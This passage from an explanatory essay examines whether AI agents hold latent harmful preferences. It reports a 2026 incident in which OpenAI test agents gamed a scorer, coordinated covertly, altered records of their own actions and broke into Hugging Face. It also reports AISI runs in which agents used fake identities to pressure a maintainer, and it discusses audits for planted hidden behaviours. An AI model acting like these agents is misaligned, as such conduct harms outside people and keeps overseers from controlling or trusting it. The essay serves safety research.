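The last column shows how much the scores depended on the tools' names. In one scenario, the researchers changed a tool's name from one about forcing higher privileges to one about enabling "direct log access", but kept its function and the warning about its consequences the same. Harmless names raised o4-mini's score from 15.8% to 59.3%. A developer who had tested only the alarming names would have badly underestimated how often this model would take the same option under a harmless name.

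### What the score measures

Sehwag and colleagues assume an agent whose goal is to finish its task and that has no malice. Because the safe tool never works, an agent with only that goal will use the harmful one, even if it has no interest in power. A high score is therefore good evidence of weak restraint, but not of a preference for the harmful option. To test for such a preference, researchers would have to let both tools work and see which one the agent picks.

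One result is weak evidence against a preference for power. When the messages offered more influence and authority, models used the harmful tool in 42.8% of tasks on average, the lowest figure for any kind of pressure. The highest was 49.0%, under financial pressure. If the models had wanted power for its own sake, we might expect offers of power to lead to the most harmful tool use. But the gap is small, and the models may not have believed the offers.

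Gemini 2.5 Pro used the harmful tool in 90.5% of self-proliferation tasks, compared with 65.5% of biological ones. Sehwag and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained models to refuse to help with weapons but not to refuse to copy themselves or take over resources. That could explain the difference without the model having a wish to spread. Models' most common justification for using the harmful tool was that the task required it.

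Misunderstood permissions explain very little of the models' behavior. When the researchers asked whether the harmful tool was allowed, the models answered no in over 99% of cases.

The score also mixes the effect of pressure with the effect of having more chances. GPT-4o used the harmful tool in 4.7% of tasks before any pressure. If it had had the same 4.7% chance at each of the thirteen stages, it would have used the tool at least once in about 46% of tasks (1 − 0.953¹³), which is close to its actual score of 46.1%. The messages did have some effect, since 22.3% of GPT-4o's harmful choices came after the first message and only 8.5% before it. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, repetition alone would give about 39%, half its actual score. Replacing the twelve pressure messages with neutral reminders would show how much of each score is due to repetition.

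All 12 models came out in 2025 or earlier, so the figures don't describe today's systems. Newer models such as GPT-5.2 rarely used unnecessarily powerful tools in Yang and colleagues' test, but that test applied no pressure. We also can't assume that more capable models will show more restraint, because Sehwag and colleagues found almost no relation between a model's general ability and its score (a correlation of about 0.10). Two incidents in July 2026 involved much more capable models with real access.

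### The break-in at Hugging Face

Starting on July 7, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a hacking test in which an agent must get into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a piece of data as proof. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives their account.

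ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. Agents given impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they found they could leave messages in a software store they all used. About 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, in which agents entered the company's internal systems and read private data.

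About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use, though OpenAI had switched off its filters against hacking for the test. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that its production guardrails would have flagged the incident as unsafe.

METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's scoring program worked, although early press coverage, such as Fortune (2026), described them as looking for answers to the test. Within hours of starting the message board, they had worked out how to produce the required proof for any task. But they believed that the scorer would read their records and fail anyone who had got the proof the wrong way, so they broke into another company to get round this check. OpenAI was running no such check, and the agents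 could have had full marks at once.

### Why the agents joined in

OpenAI first said that the models were acting "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". A Hugging Face employee who studied the intrusion told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Yet OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the agents' actions were misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. These accounts can all be right, because the agents were assigned to use one particular flaw but had come to pursue a passing mark instead.

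Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own results, because the information would help others, so the passing mark doesn't explain everything they did. Many of them thought they had already spoilt their chances by seeing the proof too early. But one agent that still had a very large budget of computing time hesitated to give it up, and other agents persuaded it to go ahead. METR attributes the rush to join the attack partly to a general inclination to help "peers". These cases are also evidence that the agents didn't put their own continued operation first, although ending a test run isn't the same as permanent deletion.

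The agents' willingness to help other agents is the best candidate for a latent preference in this case, since they should never have been able to act on it. However, a researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain situations, so they may have been doing what they were trained to do where nobody wanted them to.

The agents probably understood the rules. Their instructions said to use only the specified flaw, and METR found that agents recognised the attack as outside their task and unethical. They may have taken some later steps because they wrongly thought they were allowed to. Agents on the board gave one another assignments, which newcomers may have taken for instructions. One agent reasoned that it was free to find out what some login details gave access to, because the other agents had not placed a hold on those details.

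The evidence best fits a learned habit of gaming tests. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. The news site CyberScoop reports that OpenAI called the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security. At least 20% of the agents METR studied expressed clear interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7% did so in small trials. In the cases METR saw, the agents always said they wanted to fool the automated scorer, never people. They showed little concern that a scorer might read their reasoning, and METR suggests training may have taught them not to worry about it.

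The link to training is still an inference, because METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to examine whether particular rounds of reinforcement learning rewarded such conduct. METR's findings about motives are less certain than its counts. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, to read most of them, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

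If this explanation is right, the agents resemble the ticket-closing agent, which keeps the same goal and behaves much worse once it has more options. But the July case supports the fourth premise less than it first appears to, because the agents had already misbehaved. Their activity had overloaded the software store on July 4. OpenAI replaced the store, which erased the messages agents had left there, and restarted the tests on July 7. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI could have learnt much about this tendency from what the agents had already done.

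### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data transfers out of its systems during a routine hacking test. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off, to find out how much they can do.

AISI had made 122 attempts at two challenges, using several models. In 10 of them, an agent "took autonomous, unsanctioned action on the live internet" directed at real people and organisations, according to the institute, quoted in Cyber Daily. Of the 19 such actions, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. We can't calculate a rate for each model from these counts without knowing how many attempts each one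 made.

*AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) describes the most serious conduct, in which agents tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created false identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. According to the technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026), the attempts failed and AISI knows of no harm outside the test.

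A misunderstanding about permission is a more plausible explanation here than in the OpenAI case. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and, according to Out-Law, did not explicitly tell them what they were forbidden to do with it. An agent could have taken open access as permission to use anything it could reach. The agents may also have thought that the outsiders were part of the exercise, which would be a dangerous effect of evaluation awareness. Even so, the lack of a rule is a poor excuse for inventing people to put pressure on a stranger, since few employers would think to write a rule against that.

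The agents were trying to solve the challenge they had been assigned, which explains much of their conduct. A habit of gaming tests may also have contributed, if training had rewarded solutions regardless of how the agents reached them. The case for a separate preference for deceiving or attacking people is weak, because most attempts with the same kind of access involved neither.

AISI's surprise supports the fourth premise. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the institute found signs of "novel, potentially deceptive behaviours" and had not anticipated how severe the activity would be. Although AISI tests such systems professionally and had deliberately given them this option, it had not predicted what they would do with it.

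### When access was open and nothing happened

AISI found no unsanctioned action in 112 of its 122 attempts (92%). PropensityBench also contains many refusals. Under full pressure, o3 did not use the harmful tool in almost 90% of tasks, even though the safe tool never worked.

How reassuring this is depends on how many of the clean runs included a real opportunity. An agent that solved AISI's challenge quickly may never have considered doing anything to outsiders. In the OpenAI case, the rate depends heavily on which agents are counted. If "tens of thousands" of agents means at least 20,000, the 700 attackers were at most 3.5% of them. But of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined in, some perhaps only briefly. Most of the others probably never found the board, so the fact that they didn't attack is weak evidence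 of what they would have done there.

The 90% is also a poor estimate of what an agent would do alone. Nearly all of these agents were copies of one model, reading the same messages and encouraging one another, so their hundreds of choices are closer to one repeated decision than to independent ones.

A few agents held back. One decided not to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another had prepared an unauthorised way of learning about the scoring program, but removed it shortly before finishing because it might have spoilt the agent's own result. A simple count of restraint would include both, but only the first agent gave a reason we would want agents to act on in other situations.

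### Which options have now been open

The second premise is no longer true of some options that mattered a great deal a year or two ago:

| Option | Access | What the systems did |
|---|---|---|
| Use forbidden tools for weapons work, hacking or self-copying | Simulated | Used them in 10.5% to 79.0% of tasks under pressure, depending on the model |
| Contact agents that were supposed to work separately | Real, found by the agents | About 1,200 did so |
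| Enter another company's systems | Real, found by the agents | About 700 took part |
| Alter the record of their own actions | Real, found by the agents | About 7% of those METR studied made small trials |
| Act against outsiders on the open internet | Real, given on purpose | Did so in 10 of 122 attempts |

In three of the five rows, no developer had chosen to offer the option. OpenAI thought it had isolated its agents, and a list of their permissions would have shown them as isolated. The agents reached the other options through a store they needed for ordinary work, which broadly fits Sharkey and colleagues' idea of "reachable" capabilities. To find out which options are still untried, developers therefore have to work out what an agent could gain with the access it already has.

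As far as these cases show, the most dangerous options remain untried. In both incidents, people could still stop the agents and take back any power they held. Most of the agents coordinating the attack on Hugging Face stopped when their runs ended early on July 12, and the company locked out the rest the next day. Neither incident gave an agent a known chance to move its own weights out of a company's control, change how developers would train it, or keep a large sum of money.

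The agents at OpenAI may have come closer to some of these than METR could establish. OpenAI reports that the agents had gained control of more of its infrastructure by July 19, six days after the period METR examined. The questions METR had agreed to investigate did not include whether the agents would have done something worse with a better opportunity.

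## Whether the worry can be tested

People who worry about latent preferences can cite the break-in at Hugging Face as evidence. But when a system behaves well with a new option, they can still reply that it hasn't yet had the options that matter most. Critics object that if good behavior never counts as evidence against a latent preference, nothing could. The worry would then be consistent with any record an AI system could have, and developers couldn't use it to decide which systems to trust.

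### The charge and the replies

The legal scholar John Danaher made an early version of the charge in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015). He starts from what he has called the safety test objection, that developers could test an AI system many times in a closed environment and release it only if it always behaved well. Bostrom's answer, the treacherous turn, is that a system might behave well in order to be released.

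Danaher compares this answer to a reply in the debate about whether God exists. The philosopher William Rowe imagined a deer suffering in a forest fire with nobody around to see it. He argued that the suffering seems to serve no greater good, so it probably serves none, and a good and all-powerful God would not have allowed it. *Sceptical theists* reply that people know too little about good and evil to draw that conclusion. Both answers reject the inference from how things seem to how they are by appealing to a superior mind whose purposes people can't understand.

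Anyone who found a bleeding child tied to a tree would help, but critics say that a sceptical theist has no grounds for doing so, because the suffering might serve some good that she can't see. Danaher thinks the treacherous turn raises a similar problem, though only for beliefs about AI. If a system can hide how clever it is, a self-driving car may already be hiding its intelligence and waiting to act. One response is that this is absurd, so Bostrom should drop or revise the idea. The other is to take it seriously and shut down all AI research. Danaher doesn't choose between them, but he complains that the debate gives too much weight to mere possibilities.

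Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the theory in Yudkowsky and Soares's book can't be tested. They want testable predictions about systems that precede superintelligence, since nobody could have evidence from a superintelligent one, and they call a theory without such predictions "functionally unfalsifiable". Millions of people use AI systems every day in situations that never came up in training, and developers often give the systems new tools, yet people rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares respond that friendly conduct is weak evidence because many different goals could produce it. Barnett et al. answer that many goals could also lead a coworker to bring homemade cookies to the office, including a plan to poison everyone, but nobody should believe in such a plot without specific evidence.

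In the LessWrong commentary *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, S.K. replies that no known model could take over or live independently of people, so a model would gain nothing by trying. This exposes a weakness in the cookie example, because the colleague could have poisoned the office on any working day for years and didn't, whereas no AI system has had a comparable chance to take over. But S.K. doesn't name any smaller action that would test the theory now, so the critics' main demand remains unmet.

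*'Empiricism!' as Anti-Epistemology* (Yudkowsky, 2024) answers the general charge of unfalsifiability with a parable about a Ponzi scheme, which pays early investors with later investors' money. Everyone who has withdrawn money after two years has received 144% of what they put in. The scheme's spokesman says that observation alone shows the next investors will get the same, and that anyone who doubts it is relying on theory. His opponent replies that inferring future payments from past ones also relies on theory, not observation alone. The spokesman then calls the doubts unfalsifiable because the doubter won't say when the scheme will collapse. The opponent responds that the claim that a coin always lands heads is easier to refute than the claim that it is fair, but that this is no reason to believe it.

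The history of science supports him on this point. According to *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience*, nobody could have refuted the theory of atoms for most of its existence, because its defenders said atoms were too small to detect. This was a weakness, but it didn't make atomism a pseudoscience. Still, the coin example doesn't excuse anyone from giving odds. Someone who thinks a coin is fair says 50%, and a few hundred flips will show whether that was a good forecast.

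Danaher's comparison also fits latent preferences less well than it fits treacherous turns. The ticket agent without foresight closes tickets unread as soon as it can, so good conduct is evidence against a latent preference, provided that the agent had the relevant option and noticed it. Danaher's charge still holds in one respect, because there is always a wider set of options that a worried observer can point to after a good result.

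### Three claims with different tests

The retreat is possible because people use the same words for three claims:

- Some untried option would bring out a bad preference in this system.
- This system will do X when it gets option Y.
- Records on narrow option sets are poor predictors of conduct on wider ones.

To prove that some untried option would bring out a bad preference in an AI system, researchers would only need to find one such option. They could never refute the claim, because however many options turned out to be harmless, there would be more to try. The claim is probably also true of almost every agent, so it can't help developers choose between systems.

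A forecast about a particular system and option is much easier to check. If developers predict that the file-tidying agent will extend its own running time in fewer than one job in a thousand, they can grant the permission and count how often it does so. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports forecasts of this type for 20 categories of misbehaviour by OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The researchers estimated each rate from simulated conversations and fixed their forecasts before they looked at held-out data from real use, although they had updated their method after the model's release. The forecasts were generally within a factor of 2 to 5 of the actual rates. With an error of up to a factor of 5, a forecast of 1 in 10,000 means the actual rate could be anywhere from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 2,000.

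The researchers also hypothesised that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in ChatGPT traffic at a rate of about 3 in 100,000 or more. A single new pattern above that rate would have refuted the hypothesis, regardless of any reassuring evidence. But these forecasts concern ordinary use, where the model mostly has the options it had before.

In its general form, the argument's fourth premise is that an AI system's behavior with a narrow range of options is a poor guide to its behavior with a wider range. Testing this requires many systems, because the claim is about how often forecasts fail and how that changes as the new options become less like the old ones. A single agent may be an exception, whether it surprises its developers or behaves exactly as they expected.

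### Grue, and why possibility is not enough

In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word *grue* to show that observations alone never settle what to expect next. An object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before 2030, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is green, so they are all grue too. The hypothesis that all emeralds are grue therefore fits all the evidence, and it implies that emeralds first examined in 2030 or later will be blue.

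Nobody should expect blue emeralds, and Goodman's explanation was that people have a long history of successful predictions using "green" and none using "grue". Philosophers still dispute the explanation, but they agree that fitting the evidence isn't enough to make a hypothesis worth believing.

One can describe any AI system in a grue-like way, as behaving well with every option it has had and badly with all the others. This description fits any spotless record, just as a lift that has never failed could still drop on its next trip. If that were all there was to the worry about latent preferences, Danaher would be right to compare it with Hume's doubt about whether the sun will rise tomorrow.

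Yudkowsky accepts this standard, writing on Arbital that doubts about a system need "substantive reasons, not merely generically skeptical reasons". He rejects the comparison with sceptical theism for the same reason. A con man has an obvious motive to cultivate a warm handshake, but someone who had never heard of malaria would not expect a benevolent God to create it.

The ticket agent illustrates a substantive reason. "Close as many tickets as possible" is as simple a rule as "help the customers", and neither contains an arbitrary exception, unlike "grue", with its date, or Thorstad's example of a rule against stealing any snake except an albino one.

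Many cases fall between these two. In Yudkowsky's parable, a scientist proposes to generalise only within the obvious context, and his opponent replies that people can always dispute what the context is. A given agent may or may not treat spending fifty dollars and spending a million as the same kind of choice. Developers can argue about this beforehand, but they also need a way to find out which answer is right.

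### A test in steps

Without stated probabilities, both sides can claim the same event as support. Barnett and colleagues argued in a November 2025 essay that the most plausible risks have precedents in existing systems, such as reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating). If METR is right that the Hugging Face agents were trying to get past a scorer, the attack supports their view of what kind of misconduct to expect. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that breaking into another company is far more serious than cheating on a coding task. The essay gave no probability for such an event, so its prediction can't be scored.

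A better test would widen a system's options in steps and record forecasts before each step. Suppose developers have ten office agents from different companies, all with good records. They plan to let each agent spend fifty dollars without approval, then change the limit on its own running time, then issue login details to other agents. People not involved in the forecasting first rank these options by how unfamiliar they are, for instance by counting the attributes that no earlier option had. Otherwise someone could decide that an option was unfamiliar after its forecasts had failed.

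The developers also define misuse in advance. Before each step, forecasters write down the probability that each agent will misuse the new option at least once in 100 jobs. One group sees only the agent's record, while another also sees its training data and the results of any examination of its network. The developers keep the weights fixed throughout, because retraining an agent between steps would in effect make it a new one.

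The *Brier score*, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, measures how good the forecasts were. For each forecast, take the probability p, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and square the result. The score is the average of these squares, so 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. Suppose the group that sees only the records gives every agent a 10% chance of misuse at every step:

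| New option | Agents that misused it | Brier score | Score for forecasting the true share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spend fifty dollars | 1 of 10 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Change its own running time | 3 of 10 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Issue login details | 6 of 10 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

In the last row, for example, six forecasts missed by 0.9 and four by 0.1, which gives (6 × 0.81 + 4 × 0.01)/10 = 0.49.

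The gap matters more than the raw score. An event that happens about half the time is harder to forecast than a rare one, so even someone who knows exactly how common misuse is can get a worse score. Subtracting that person's score leaves the error from misjudging how often agents would misuse the option. In this example, the gap grows as the options become less familiar, as we would expect from the fourth premise.

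The same scoring would apply to pessimists. Someone who forecast 60% at every step would be exactly right about login details but off by 0.25 on the fifty dollars. Over all three steps, the pessimist would average 0.29 and the group that trusted the records 0.28. Both would have done better to forecast 50% at every step.

Ten agents are too few for firm conclusions. If each had a 10% chance of misusing an option, three or more would misuse it about 7% of the time, so the middle row could easily be bad luck.

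The worry would be weaker if, across dozens of varied systems, the gap stayed near zero as the options became less familiar. It would be stronger if the gap grew and most of the errors were in the dangerous direction. Direction matters because predictions can also be too pessimistic, as most people's were about the lost-wallet experiment, where larger sums made people more honest. Both sides should state before the first step what size of gap would change their minds.

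The result could also be mixed, with forecasts based on records getting worse while those based on training data hold up. The fourth premise would then be right about records, but developers could partly compensate by forecasting from training data. Brown and Young had some success with this approach for agents in mazes. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tries it on language models, with over 5,000 questions about 17 models, 32 training datasets and 16 kinds of failure. A language model reads a dataset and rates how strongly and broadly the data would push a model trained on it towards misbehaviour. A simple statistical model then combines this rating with how common the failure is and how prone the model was to it before training. The paper concludes that many failures look predictable before training, but that the forecasts can't yet reliably guide the choice of training data.

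### Looking inside the model

Examining a system's internal processes could help test for preferences over options that developers consider too risky to offer. Yudkowsky suggests monitoring an AI's thoughts and keeping a permanent log, to catch the first intention to hide them before the AI can act on it. Bostrom has warned that a clever enough system might disguise its thoughts even under such monitoring. Researchers may not know what to look for when searching for a latent preference, even though the system isn't trying to hide it.

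Researchers can test how well such searches work by planting something in a model and checking whether investigators find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues had teams search a model for a planted objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test built from 56 versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers trained each version to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or secretly favouring a country, and then trained it not to confess. A language model acting as the investigator questioned each version and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

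The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used another model to write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or alter a network's internal activity did less well. They raised the average success rate on the easiest targets from 40.2% to 46.9%, but made little difference on models trained from examples of the behaviour. A method meant to push the target towards honesty lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%.

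Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. When they had trained the target on documents describing it, the best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs. The tool helped much less when the target had learnt from examples, and hardly at all when such a target had also received the stronger training against confession. Reinforcement learning rewards behaviour without describing it, so the targets trained on examples are probably the better guide to tendencies that developers instil by accident.

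Two features of the test limit what it can show about untried options. First, all 56 models displayed their planted behaviour more often than the original model did, and the investigator spotted some behaviours, such as flattery, in ordinary replies. A preference about an option that has never come up can't be spotted this way until someone describes the option. Second, the investigator always ends with ten guesses, so the success rate doesn't measure how often it would report a problem in a model that has none. Developers who don't already know the answer would have to check every guess, and they can't check guesses about the most dangerous options by offering the model those options.

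### The step nobody can rehearse

Developers cannot rehearse giving a system decisive power, meaning enough power that people could no longer take it back, so they have to forecast that step from the trend in earlier ones. If forecasts had stayed accurate through twenty increasingly unfamiliar steps, it would be reasonable to expect the next to be fairly accurate too. But people could withdraw every option in those twenty steps. As with the agent that bought staplers before it could buy computing power, the system's choices among such options don't show how much weight it gives to being beyond anyone's control.

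Barnett and colleagues doubt that there is a sharp line between AI systems being unable to take over and being able to. They expect AI systems to spend a long time in a middle range of power, like Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which can't take over the world. During that time, developers could observe problems and correct them. If this is right, the last increase in power will resemble the one before it in most respects, and forecasts of how AI systems will behave after it will be more accurate than if power arrives all at once.

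Yudkowsky and Soares reply with a story about people who enslave young dragons. Whether the dragons grow up quickly or slowly, once fully grown they nod to each other and roast their owners. Barnett and colleagues answer that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether the speed matters. For AI systems, whether speed matters probably depends on whether they are waiting. Gradual growth can give warning of a latent preference, but a system that waits for the last step, like the ticket agent with foresight, would produce a long run of accurate forecasts. Developers would need evidence from inside the model to catch it, and the best tool in AuditBench missed the planted behaviour in 42% of runs.
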